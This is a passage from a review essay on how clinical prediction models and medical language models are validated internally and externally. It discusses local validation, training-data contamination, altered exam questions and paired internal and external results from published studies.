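In practice, prevalence seldom changes alone. Debray and colleagues note that the accuracy of a diagnostic test can vary with the patients, which is called spectrum bias. A hospital with fewer bleeds may also have milder ones, which clinicians describe in vaguer terms, so sensitivity could fall too. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* describes a cardiovascular model that researchers moved from specialist centers to ordinary hospitals. The patients there were older and had more risk factors, but the outcome was less common, and the model severely overestimated their risk.

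### The case for generalizing from an external test

A good result at another hospital rules out some explanations for a good internal score. If the model had depended on Hospital A's templates, it would probably have done badly at a hospital without them. Success at a third hospital with different software and patients would rule out more. Justice and colleagues compare this to testing a scientific hypothesis. They say that the more numerous and varied the settings in which a system proves accurate, the more likely it is to work in an untested one. Collins and colleagues agree but add that success there is not guaranteed.

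The value of a successful external test depends on how the new setting differs from the original. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, discusses a model that predicts death in hospital patients with cirrhosis. Its developers used data from 115 centers, and it then reached an AUROC of 0.859 in 28,670 American veterans. Few medical models have had such a broad test. But 96% of the veterans were men, so even this large test provides little evidence about how well the model's probabilities and thresholds suit women.

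Like Collins and colleagues, Van Calster and colleagues object to calling a model "validated", and they would still object if the model had a much better record. They regard a single external study as a snapshot of one setting.

Their figures for a model of death from covid-19 show how widely results can differ between cohorts. Researchers tested the model in 24 cohorts from 16 countries and found a pooled AUROC of 0.77. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range of results to expect in a new cohort, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model could overestimate deaths fourfold in one hospital and underestimate them by almost half in another. A team that tested it in only one cohort might have reported that it was excellent or that it was poor, depending on the cohort.

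Time has similar effects. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so it could still rank patients by risk, but its predicted percentages became much too high. A model's predictions will also start to look too high if doctors act on its warnings and prevent deaths.

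This objection is convincing against calling a model "validated" and against claims from a single site. It is less damaging to the argument from many varied tests, which doesn't depend on certainty. It also implies that researchers should report how much performance varied between sites, because an average over 24 cohorts doesn't show how far results at a twenty-fifth hospital might differ from it.

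### Testing for the intended setting

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, start instead from where people plan to use the model. Their example is T-MACS, which estimates the probability of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it on data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city. That test was suitable for use in Manchester but would be of limited value to a London hospital, which would need a test on its own patients. A later study in Australia and New Zealand would help hospitals there but offers little evidence for Britain.

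On this view, external validation is sometimes unnecessary. If Hospital A wants a model only for itself and has a large, representative dataset, careful internal validation already measures performance where the model will be used. Sperrin and colleagues attach two conditions. The team must correct for optimism by repeating every step of model building, and it should check results in different periods and patient groups. A gap in time always remains, because the hospital will use the model on patients who arrive after the study.

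For a language model, that time gap may be the weak point, since a hospital can change its templates suddenly. Hospital A would also have to be sure that no other hospital would use the model, and vendors and neighboring hospitals tend to become interested once a success is published.

An external test can also lack a purpose. Researchers often choose a dataset because it is available, not because anyone intends to use the model on similar patients. Publishing rules can encourage this. Some journals refuse papers that present a new model without external validation, a policy that Collins and colleagues call outdated and misinformed. Van Calster and colleagues worry that the policy leads authors to report only a favorable result from one setting.

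A review published in August 2026 supports these concerns. It covered oncology prediction studies from June and July 2023, 89 of which included an external validation. In 78 of those, the authors were testing a model they had developed in the same paper. The validation data in 31 studies came in clusters, such as several hospitals, but no study examined whether performance varied among centers or subgroups. Authors often gave no clear aim for the validation. The reviewers suggest that researchers may sometimes treat external validation as a procedural step instead of designing it to measure transportability. They inferred this from what the papers reported and had no direct evidence of motives, but a team seriously interested in transportability would probably not ignore differences between its own hospitals.

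### The proposal to replace external validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, go further. They want recurring local validation to replace external validation as the test that matters. Each hospital would proceed as follows:

1. Test the model on the hospital's own past records.
2. Run it in "silent mode", recording its outputs on current patients without showing them to clinicians, and compare them with what actually happened.
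3. Fine-tune the model on the data from the silent period if necessary.
4. Put it into use, monitor its performance, and repeat the test at regular intervals.

Their main example is a model that Epic, a medical records software company, sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on three health systems. Later studies at other sites found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would adapt a new version to each hospital's patients.

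Youssef and colleagues also argue that some models should not generalize. A model that predicts readmission depends on how a hospital discharges and follows up its patients, so they would want an explanation if it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. In the shorter published version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), they add that clinicians at different hospitals may act differently on the same output, so only a local test can show whether a model is useful.

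Futoma and colleagues had made a related argument three years earlier. In their infection example, the system's failure at the rural hospital gives the large hospital, where it works, no reason to abandon it. They also argue that demanding universal rules can produce systems that are mediocre everywhere. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) offers some support from intensive care, where simple models trained only on local data often outperformed complex ones trained elsewhere.

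This reasoning applies to some tasks more than others. Readmission depends heavily on local practice, so a single readmission model for every hospital is a doubtful goal. Whether a letter names warfarin does not depend on local practice in the same way, and a system that can extract drug names at only one hospital has a defect. Many language tasks are more like extracting drug names than predicting readmission, although clinical notes are full of local habits. Futoma and colleagues make a similar exception for research on the causes of disease, where they say broad generalizability is desirable.

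Despite its title, the proposal also does not fully replace external validation, because Hospital B is still doing external validation when it tests Hospital A's unchanged model on its own records. The validation is internal only if Hospital B first fine-tunes the model and then tests it on its own held-out letters, which takes more labeled data.

Results from several other sites are still useful before local testing begins, because they help a hospital choose two or three models to test. Collins and colleagues count more than 600 models for predicting the course of covid-19 and more than 300 for cardiovascular disease, too many for any hospital to try them all. Outside results also help a journal reader or regulator who has no hospital in which to run a test. Local results could serve the same purposes if hospitals published them, but Collins and colleagues suspect that unfavorable validations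 tend to go unpublished.

A compromise is to develop a model on data from many places and then adjust it locally. Ploddi and colleagues describe a study that combined models from five American databases, leaving out one database at a time for testing. The combined models ranked patients in the unseen database better, but their probabilities remained poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues also find that calibration usually varies more between places than ranking does. This suggests that a hospital may be able to use a model from elsewhere to rank cases but set its own baseline and threshold. However, Sperrin and colleagues question how feasible it would be to maintain and keep track of many local versions.

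### Cost, and what small hospitals can do

The practical objection to local validation is the work of labelling cases. Van Calster and colleagues quote a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. If 5% of letters record a bleed, a clinician must read about 2,000 letters to find 100 of them, which takes about 67 hours at two minutes a letter. A hospital that writes 2,000 discharge letters a year would need a full year's letters for each round of validation.

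The hospital could save time by reading only the letters that the model flags. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, there would be about 280 of these, enough to estimate the positive predictive value and therefore how many false alarms to expect. But the hospital would not see the bleeds that the model missed. There would be about 10 of them among the 1,720 unflagged letters, and a random sample of 300 of those letters would probably contain only one or two, too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely.

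Where a full local test is impossible, Sperrin and colleagues suggest using results from another hospital and stating the difference openly, as a "validation gap". The hospital should compare its setting, patients and eligibility criteria with those in the existing study. It may also be able to reweight the results. Suppose that at a larger hospital, Hospital C, the model finds 95% of bleeds in surgical letters and 80% in medical letters. At Hospital C, 70% of the letters with bleeds are surgical, which gives an overall sensitivity of 90.5%. If only 20% are surgical at the small hospital, the estimate is:

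0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 80% = 83%

The calculation assumes that the model performs equally well on surgical letters at both hospitals, and likewise on medical letters. It cannot correct for abbreviations or templates that Hospital C does not use. More broadly, Youssef and colleagues point out that there is no validated way to measure how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients can have very different routines. They would still want a pilot phase, and they argue that silent mode makes one possible even without usable past records. They cite a patient deterioration model that researchers adapted to covid-19 with a small amount of data from the first weeks of the pandemic.

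That answer works better for common events than for rare ones, and it requires staff who can run the software and check its output. The hospitals least able to do this are often those that developers' datasets leave out. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that repeatedly underrepresenting regions with little data may perpetuate global health inequity. Small hospitals with the same record system could share the work by each labeling a few hundred letters under common rules. They would need to report each hospital's results as well as the total, because a good average could hide a hospital where the model fails.

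## What counts as external when a model's training data are unknown

The tests described so far require knowing where the development data came from. For a commercial language model, often only the vendor knows this.

### Several layers of development

A language model usually goes through several rounds of development before a hospital uses it, and each round can use data from a different source. The vendor pretrains the model, another company may fine-tune it on medical data, and hospital staff then choose a prompt and a threshold. "Internal" and "external" describe a single comparison between development data and test data. Here there are at least three comparisons, and the same test data can be internal to one round and external to another.

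Public test sets, often called benchmarks, are a particular problem because anyone who collects text from the web is likely to collect them too. In *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024) state that the training data of generative models include almost all public datasets. They advise against testing on such datasets unless researchers can show that the model was not trained on the task, or that the data appeared after its training ended. They also count worked examples in a prompt as training.

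If the pretraining text contained the test questions, the test measures only apparent performance and is neither internal nor external validation. If the text contained only earlier questions by the same exam board, the test is internal validation, because the two sets of questions share a source. A team that finds leakage within its own dataset can split the data again, but only the vendor can remove test questions from pretraining text.

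A data source includes the process that produced the data as well as the place they came from. Doctors write case reports for journals and ward notes for their colleagues, so a model trained on a hospital's case reports can still be externally validated on its ward notes. If place alone defined the source, external validation of models trained on web text would be impossible at most large hospitals, since the web probably contains published case reports from them.

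### Looking for contamination

Contamination is the presence of test material, or near copies of it, in a model's training data. Researchers who cannot search those data have to rely on indirect signs.

The simplest safeguard is to test on material that appeared after the vendor stopped collecting text. This requires material that is really new and an accurate cut-off date that covers any later fine-tuning. Exam material is often not new. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) studied several exams, including the LEK, which all doctors in Poland take before they can practice. LEK questions sometimes recur in later years, word for word or almost, so a model could have learned part of the 2026 exam from an earlier one. The study found no consistent drop in scores on the most recent exams, but this is only weak evidence against contamination,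 because recurring questions would hide a drop.

Another method is to give a model the first half of a test item and ask it to complete the rest. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) did this with 180 medical exam questions and 12 models. One version of the request named the dataset, and the other called the text a medical exam question. If the models had memorized the dataset, its name should have helped them. On a 100-point scale of shared word sequences, the completions averaged 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Completions were nearly verbatim in 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it.

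This makes word-for-word memorization of those questions unlikely, but it does not rule out contamination. Miao and colleagues warn that a model may have memorized data it cannot regenerate, and they want researchers who test on public data to list this possibility as a limitation. A model could also have learned the answer to a question without learning the question's wording. Tests based on the probability a model assigns to each word can detect fainter traces, but many commercial services do not release those probabilities.

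Other probes flag too many questions as memorized. Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the question. The best model produced a matching question 26.8% of the time, but when the researchers had another model inspect 120 of the matches, it classified 107 as inferable from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge. None reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

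Models also scored higher on questions they could reconstruct than on those they could not (88.4% against 81.0%). This difference disappeared in an analysis that compared models on the same question. The likely explanation is that some questions are easy both to reconstruct and to answer.

Lasik and colleagues tested for contamination with a quiz in which a model must pick the original wording of an exam question from several altered versions. They ran it on exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. For one model, Qwen3.5-35B, the estimated contamination was about 9% for 2015, 6% for 2020 and 10% for 2026. The model was not supposed to have seen the 2026 exam, so either the quiz gives positive results without contamination or questions repeated from earlier exams caused them, and the data are not enough to tell which.

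The quiz also covers only the questions, and answers can be much harder to find online. Lasik and colleagues searched the web for 194 LEK questions from 2023 and found pages with the same or an equivalent question for 169 of them, but only 36 pages gave the correct answer. Many of the other pages were on paid study sites that hid the answer. For a more specialized Polish exam, the search found no page with both a question and its answer. Such a search cannot rule out exposure through books, deleted pages or paywalled material.

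The methods look for different things, so their results can differ widely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports three checks on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. A search for overlapping text flagged 13.8% of the sampled questions. Indirect wording lowered accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points. A probe that asks models to guess hidden parts of a question flagged 72.5%. The paper treats the checks as supporting one another because they rank the subject categories in the same order. This shared ranking may be good evidence about which subjects are most exposed, but the overall amount of contamination remains very uncertain.

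### Experiments with altered exam questions

Researchers can also alter the test questions. If a model relies on memorized questions, its score should fall on versions that require the same knowledge in another form. Scores fell substantially in three recent experiments.

| Experiment | Alteration | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | "None of the other answers" replaces the correct answer | 63 of 68 (93%) | 57 of 68 (84%) |
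| Bedi and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | Same | 55 of 68 (81%) | 29 of 68 (43%) |
| Lasik and colleagues, best of 21 models | Three changes to the answer format | 77% | 47% |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, average of 12 models | No answer choices shown | 82% | 51% |

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with 100 questions from MedQA, a public set based on the American medical licensing exam. They replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. All six models did worse on the altered questions than on the originals, and the drop was smallest for the two that reason step by step before answering.

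Lasik and colleagues made the same substitution on Polish exams. They also removed choices that combined several statements, such as "1 and 3", and asked the model to list every correct statement. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English versions and 31 on the Polish ones. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment, the two MedGemma models, which Google built for medicine, lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points.

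These drops do not measure contamination, because the alterations also change how hard the questions are. A guess among five choices is right one time in five. A question with three statements, at least one of them correct, has seven possible answers, and one with five statements has 31. Removing the choices can leave a question with several good answers. One item in Nananukul and Kejriwal's set asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing. The answer key lists CRISPR, so a model that named another real tool would probably be marked wrong.

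A model's tendency to favor certain answers also affects its score. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored 33% on the LEK before the substitution and 61% after it. It strongly favored "none of the answers is correct", which had become the right choice.

Bedi and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. They may be right, but no doctors took the altered questions, so it is unclear how far a competent person's score would have dropped. Lasik and colleagues found large drops in scores but little evidence of contamination, which suggests that answer format explains much of the effect. Altered questions can also miss contamination, because a model that learned the answer from a published explanation may still get the new version right.

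The experiments are more useful as evidence about transportability. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis does not give it five options that include the correct one, so the average of 51% without choices is more informative for that use than the 82% with them, even if strict marking explains part of the difference.

### Checking each development step

Since no method can show that a model's training data are free of test material, a single label for the whole test will often be a guess. It is more informative to go through the development steps one at a time:

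1. List every step that shaped the system. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning, the wording of the prompt, any worked examples, the settings and the threshold. It also includes changes that the team made after looking at errors.
2. Name the source of the data used in each step, or write "undisclosed".
3. Ask whether the test cases share that source.

If the test data share no source with the data used at any step of development, the test is external. If they share a source with the data used at one step, the test is internal with respect to that step, and the paper should state which step it is. If the test cases are the same cases the team used in development, the result is apparent performance. When a source is undisclosed, the researchers should explain why overlap is likely or unlikely. One good reason to think it unlikely is that the test cases come from private records that no vendor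 had access to.

Under a strict reading of the definition of external validation, the whole test is internal if any step shares a source with the test cases. This can seem harsh when the only shared step is a small prompt change. Listing the steps lets readers judge how much the overlap matters.

### Hard cases

The table applies this check to five common situations.

| Case | Shared source | Classification |
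|---|---|---|
| A general model, without local tuning, on one hospital's private records | Very unlikely | External, at one site |
| A model tuned on one public dataset and tested on another | Unlikely for the tuning if the datasets have different origins; unknown for pretraining | External to the tuning only |
| A prompt tuned at the test hospital | Yes, through the prompt | Internal |
| Licensing-exam questions from a new exam board | Often unknown | At best external for answering exam questions |
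| The same model after a vendor update | Unknown for the new training | A new model that needs its own test |

Private hospital records are the clearest case of external data, provided that the team wrote the prompt without trying it on them. There is a small risk that the vendor obtained some of the records, for instance through a data-sharing agreement or because staff pasted notes into a chatbot. The hospital can check its agreements and ask staff about chatbot use. Using records from after the model's release removes the risk for that version.

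Datasets with different names may still be closely related. MedQA comes from the American licensing exam, and MedBullets contains cases written to prepare students for later stages of the same exam. Its questions would therefore be similar in style to those used to tune a model on MedQA. MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams, would be a more distant test. All three datasets are public, so any of them may have been in a model's pretraining data. A paper that calls such a test external should specify that it is external to the fine-tuning data.

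Miao and colleagues treat the prompt as a setting that researchers tune during development, and they want researchers to use separate cases for tuning it. They cite earlier studies that used 5% of the data or at least 50 to 100 samples. Suppose Hospital B tunes a prompt on 100 of its letters and tests it on 500 others from the same year. This is a sound internal validation of the complete system, but it would be weaker evidence for Hospital C because the prompt might include a rule that suits only Hospital B's letter template.

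Adjusting a prompt to a dataset usually causes less overfitting than fine-tuning, because a prompt can hold far less information about the dataset than millions of weights can. But one sentence in the prompt about a local template can still change the result for hundreds of letters.

**Licensing-exam questions.** Testing a model on an exam from another country could count as external validation for the task of answering exam questions, if the exam's source played no part in development and the model is unchanged. It would not support a claim about reading clinic notes, because exam questions are not clinical material. An exam writer has already selected the relevant facts, left out most irrelevant ones and made sure that there is an answer.

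*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 national medical exams. The models scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. A hospital could not use these exam scores to predict how many bleeding complications the models would miss in its letters.

In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, leading models scored 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge and 45% to 69% on tests meant to resemble practice. The two groups of tests used different tasks and scoring, so the difference between the ranges does not measure how much performance falls in practice. Many of the practice tests were also simulations. The review cites an analysis of 761 evaluation studies, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

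A test result applies only to the version tested. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (Alabbad and Alhoshan, 2026) points out that vendors routinely update commercial models without announcing it. A system that passed its test one month may produce different errors or a different output format the next. The vendor may also have trained the new version on a test set published in the meantime, so a test that was external for the old version may be contaminated for the new one.

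Alabbad and Alhoshan ask researchers to report the exact model version, the time of each run and the full prompt. Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the model identifier, settings and time of every request, and limit their conclusions to the versions available on those dates. A hospital can avoid unannounced updates by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. Otherwise, it can keep a set of labeled cases private and retest the model on them after each update. Those cases become development data once the hospital uses the results to revise its prompt or choose between versions.

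### The VALID study in Johannesburg

A study can fall between these categories. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) reports on VALID, which tested ten commercial models at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The researchers collected 539 records of patients who went home between March and October 2025. Each record included clinical notes, laboratory results and at least one further investigation, such as a scan. Pairs of specialists agreed on a diagnosis for 300 patients, and these diagnoses formed the reference standard.

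The best model, GPT-5.1, averaged 3.35 on a combined scale from 1 to 5 for diagnosis and safety. The diagnoses that ward doctors had made during the patients' stays averaged 2.50. But the researchers had picked 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the ward doctors disagreed strongly. On the other 139, which the researchers sampled mostly at random, the averages were 3.43 and 2.63.

The team did not train or fine-tune any model, and the records were private, which suggests the test was external. The other development steps make this less clear.

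| Development step | Source | Do the test cases share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and other training by the vendors | Undisclosed | Very unlikely, because the records were private |
| Fine-tuning | None | No |
| Model settings | Vendors' defaults, except for a higher reasoning level in GPT-5.1 | No |
| Choice of prompt | Six versions tried while the team was collecting data | Probably |
| Size of the report images | Changed after a review of cases from the hospital | Yes |

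The researchers explored six versions of the prompt "with the goal of optimising results", but their description of this step does not identify the cases they used. If they used Baragwanath records, they chose the prompt on data from the same source as the test. Trying six prompts leaves less room for inflated accuracy than trying 20. In the earlier example, where every prompt had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of six would score about 85% on average, or less if the prompts failed on the same letters.

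The team changed the images because it had mistakenly supplied radiology reports as images of 128 by 128 pixels, too small for a person to read. It discovered this while senior specialists were reviewing 20 disputed cases, and reran all the models with larger images. In a comparison of seven models, six improved, by 0.09 to 0.37 points on a 5-point scale. Strictly speaking, the team changed the system after seeing its results on the test cases, although correcting the error was clearly right.

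VALID is therefore a strong external test of the vendors' models but a weaker one of the complete system, which includes the prompt. The shared steps probably have little effect on comparisons between models, since all ten received the same prompt and records, but they could slightly raise the models' scores relative to the ward's.

Bassett and colleagues report running all the models in October 2025, but they list a GPT-5.1 version dated November 13, 2025. This inconsistency hardly affects the risk of contamination, because the records were private. In a study that relied on a date cut-off, a similar one could determine whether the test was external.

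### Other uses of the term

Bassett and colleagues do not call VALID an external validation. They write that external validation at other hospitals, and in other settings in low- and middle-income countries, is still needed to establish how well the results generalize. They use the term to mean testing beyond the first hospital, even though the models had no known connection to that hospital. Their caution about generalizing is justified for any test at a single hospital.

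Alabbad and Alhoshan use "external validation" much more broadly. They reviewed 19 studies of healthcare systems that combine speech recognition with language models and counted 12 as having some external validation "beyond internal test set evaluation". The most common form was evaluation by clinicians, in eight studies. Six used satisfaction questionnaires, four simulated a clinical workflow, and some studies used more than one method. One study put its system into practice with 2,006 physicians.

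The involvement of people outside the development team does not by itself make any of these activities external validation. If eight doctors graded notes generated from the developers' own recordings, the cases would still come from the developers. A satisfaction questionnaire measures whether users like a system, not whether it is accurate. Wide use in practice would involve new patients, but adoption alone does not measure how well the system performs on them. A reader who took the figure of 12 in 19 to mean tests on data from elsewhere would have too favorable a picture of the field.

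*Development and Validation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Neurosurgery* (Ho, Guan and colleagues, 2025) also uses "external validation" for a review by clinicians. The paper describes NeuroBot, a chatbot that answers questions from neurosurgery patients. In the phase it calls internal validation, six nurses and two medical students rated three models' answers to 306 questions. In the "external validation", five nurses and five neurosurgeons rated 50 responses from the chosen system. These responses covered the same eight topics, and the team selected them to include low, moderate and high ratings from the first phase. One of the sample questions, about wound care at the puncture site, appears in both phases.

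The average accuracy rating was 5.28 out of 6 for the best model in the first phase and 5.70 in the second. The chatbot was familiar with the material in the second phase, so these ratings don't compare internal and external performance. The raters were different, and the team had planned to refine the system between the phases, so either change could explain the increase.

The second phase provides useful evidence that specialists found the answers accurate. To validate NeuroBot externally, the team could collect patients' questions at another hospital and put them to the locked chatbot. The same ten clinicians could rate the answers, because only the questions need to come from a new source.

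## How results change between internal and external tests

The same model can score slightly higher at a second hospital or much lower, depending on how researchers build the test. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, to flag intensive care notes that use stigmatizing terms about addiction, such as "alcohol abuse". The training notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The team then tested the tuned model, without further training, on intensive care notes from the University of Wisconsin's health system and compared it with a plain keyword search.

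The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 for stigmatizing notes and the F1 for all other notes. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how much each score could vary by chance from one sample of cases to another.

| Test set | Notes | Share stigmatizing | Tuned model | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, held out | 11,586 | 46% | 0.970 (0.970–0.973) | 0.680 |
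| Wisconsin, balanced sample | 4,144 | 50% | 0.978 (0.974–0.983) | 0.849 |
| Wisconsin, all notes | 288,130 | 0.72% | 0.759 (0.747–0.772) | 0.699 |

The same error rates can produce both Wisconsin scores, though the scores look contradictory. Both fit a model that finds about 97% of the stigmatizing notes and wrongly flags about 1.25% of the others. In the balanced sample, that means about 2,000 correct flags and 26 false alarms. The full set has 286,058 notes without stigmatizing language, so the same rate produces about 3,600 false alarms. As a result, only about 36% of the flags are correct.

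Sethi and colleagues suspect that the score fell because of the balanced training data, which probably made the model flag notes too readily. The change of hospital may have had little effect. Stigmatizing notes were rare in Boston too, at under 2% of the progress notes they searched, so a test there at the natural rate would probably also have scored well below 0.970.

The small rise from 0.970 to 0.978 may not mean much either. The keyword search's score also rose, from 0.680 to 0.849. Since a keyword search cannot adapt to a hospital, this suggests that the balanced Wisconsin notes were easier. The Boston test set included notes in which a listed word was harmless, such as "junky" describing a cough. On the Boston notes that contained a listed word, the keyword search scored 0.340 and the tuned model scored 0.896.

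The labels at both hospitals came from the same procedure, which began with a list of terms and labeled any note containing none of them as not stigmatizing. An addiction specialist reviewed 93 of the tuned model's apparent false positives and found that 10 of the notes were stigmatizing. An external test that reuses the labeling procedure cannot reveal this kind of error, because the labels at both hospitals contain it.

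### Other paired results

Four more papers report both internal and external scores for models trained on one task. *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance* (2026) compares models that identify the drugs in records of overdose deaths. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (2026) covers models tuned on Spanish-language records from one hospital and tested on documents from another. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* (2026), a classifier sorts patients' online questions into eight types of request. *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* (2025) describes how BERT, a small language model, assigns injury codes to trauma patients.

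| Task and model | Measure | Internal score | External score | External test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose drugs, BioClinicalBERT | Macro F1 | 0.998 | 0.966 (0.966–0.967) | Separate death records |
| Overdose drugs, Llama-3.2 3B | Macro F1 | 0.994 (0.992–0.996) | 0.959 (0.953–0.966) | Same |
| Overdose drugs, Qwen-3 1.7B | Macro F1 | 0.984 (0.980–0.986) | 0.968 (0.961–0.974) | Same |
| Psychiatric concepts, Mixtral-8x7B | Macro F1 | About 0.80 | About 0.78 | 309 documents |
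| Psychiatric concepts, Qwen2.5-7B | Macro F1 | About 0.81 | About 0.65 | Same |
| Patient questions, trained classifier | Weighted F1 | 0.680 | 0.582 | 497 questions |
| Injury codes, BERT | Accuracy | 0.897 | 0.713 | 244 patients |

(The psychiatric scores are worked out from the losses that the paper gives in points and percentages. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size.)

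In the injury-code paper, the share of wrong codes rose from about 10% on the internal test to 29% on the external test, so a hospital relying on the internal result would get nearly three times as many errors as it expected. The paper calls this fall in performance slight and says the model generalizes strongly. It suggests that data distributions differ between institutions, which is plausible but does not identify what differed. The 244 patients had injuries in 83 code categories, so the model may have done badly on codes that were rare in training.

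In the psychiatric study, two models had almost the same internal score but lost 0.02 and 0.16 on external data, so internal scores alone would not have shown which model would do better on external data. Most of the 0.16 loss came from concepts that the model missed. Across all the tuned models, larger ones lost less, with a rank correlation of −0.91 between size and loss. *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, a 2026 study of messages from patients taking HIV drugs, also found that larger models generally did better on external data.

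The overdose models also changed order. Qwen-3 had the lowest internal score of the three and the highest external one, although the external scores were within 0.01 of each other. The original BERT, which lacks BioClinicalBERT's pretraining on clinical text, scored only 0.723 on the external records. The overdose paper cites this as evidence that medical pretraining helps a model generalize. In the HIV study, however, the general models beat the clinical ones after fine-tuning, by 0.01 to 0.11 in macro F1.

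### Harder cases

A fall in score can mean that the new cases are harder for any model. A classifier of patient questions was trained on questions from one hospital's service on the messaging app WeChat. The external questions came from Haodf, a national website where more people seek a first consultation. The classifier's weighted F1 fell by 9.8 points on these questions. The scores of two language models with no training on the task also fell, by about 20 points, to 0.39.

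According to the paper, the change of platform hurt the untrained models more. But these models had not learned from either platform's labeled questions, so the fall in their scores suggests that the Haodf questions were harder or fitted the eight categories less well. Alternatively, the researchers may have fitted the prompt to the first platform. If the questions were harder, the 9.8-point fall overstates how much the change of platform hurt the classifier. The classifier's lead over the better untrained model grew from 8.5 points to 19.2.

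Longer documents can have a similar effect. *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports* (2025) describes a Llama-3.1 8B model tuned to find unexpected findings that need follow-up. Its 460 external reports were about 40% longer than its 250 internal test reports and had nearly twice as many relevant sentences per report. 62% of the external reports contained such a finding, compared with 42% of the internal ones. If a model catches each relevant sentence 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will miss nothing in 90% of reports with one such sentence, but in only 81% of reports with two. Its score per report would then fall even though its accuracy per sentence stayed the same.

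### When the two tests measure different things

Some external tests cover so much less than the internal test that the difference between the two scores is meaningless. In *Synoptic reporting by summarizing cancer pathology reports using large language models*, Rajaganapathy, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 to fill in the standard fields of a pathology summary, such as tumor size and laterality (which side of the body it is on). They used 7,774 Mayo Clinic reports with 22 fields and held out 20% for testing, with no patient in both parts. On the held-out reports, their automated measure of similarity in meaning corresponded to an average accuracy of 77% by human marking.

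The external test used 40 progress notes about breast and pancreatic cancer from a public dataset. Only four of the 22 fields had matching labels in that dataset. The researchers marked the answers by hand. The tuned model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on two of the four fields, histologic type and laterality, but lost on tumor site and procedure.

Rajaganapathy and colleagues conclude that their method generalizes, because it performed about as well as GPT-4o on the external notes. That comparison doesn't show whether the tuned model did better or worse there than at Mayo. Privacy rules prevented the team from running GPT-4o on the Mayo reports, so its scores can't be used to judge which set of documents was harder. The other 18 fields, including tumor size and the number of lymph nodes involved, had no external test. The team acknowledges this narrow coverage as a limitation.

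Reviews can have the same problem when they compare falls in performance across studies. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, reviewed 11 studies and found that diagnostic performance fell on external data. That finding comes from two studies, both of models that combine a language model with brain scans.

One of the models sorted people into three groups: Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and normal. Its accuracy was 0.94 on 2,244 internal test cases, 0.86 on 840 cases from one outside collection and 0.89 on 1,680 from another. However, its developers had picked the version that did best on the internal test cases, so the 0.94 is probably too high and the real drop in accuracy is probably smaller than it appears.

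The other model's accuracy fell from 0.97 on the internal test to 0.81 on the external test. The external dataset had no people with mild impairment, so the model only had to separate Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. That is usually easier than sorting people into three groups, so the 16-point difference may understate the loss.

This second model also predicted results on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking. Its R², the share of the variation in those results that the predictions account for, fell from 0.90 to 0.25. R² can fall simply because the patients are more alike:

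R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the true results)

If the errors stayed the same size, the true results would have to be about 2.7 times less spread out in the external dataset to produce this fall. A difference that large seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, so the errors probably grew too.

Adiniaev and colleagues argue that the fundamental problem is differences between datasets, not model design, because older image classifiers show similar drops in performance. This may be true, but two studies with such different flaws are weak evidence for it.

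### Later patients and a common test set

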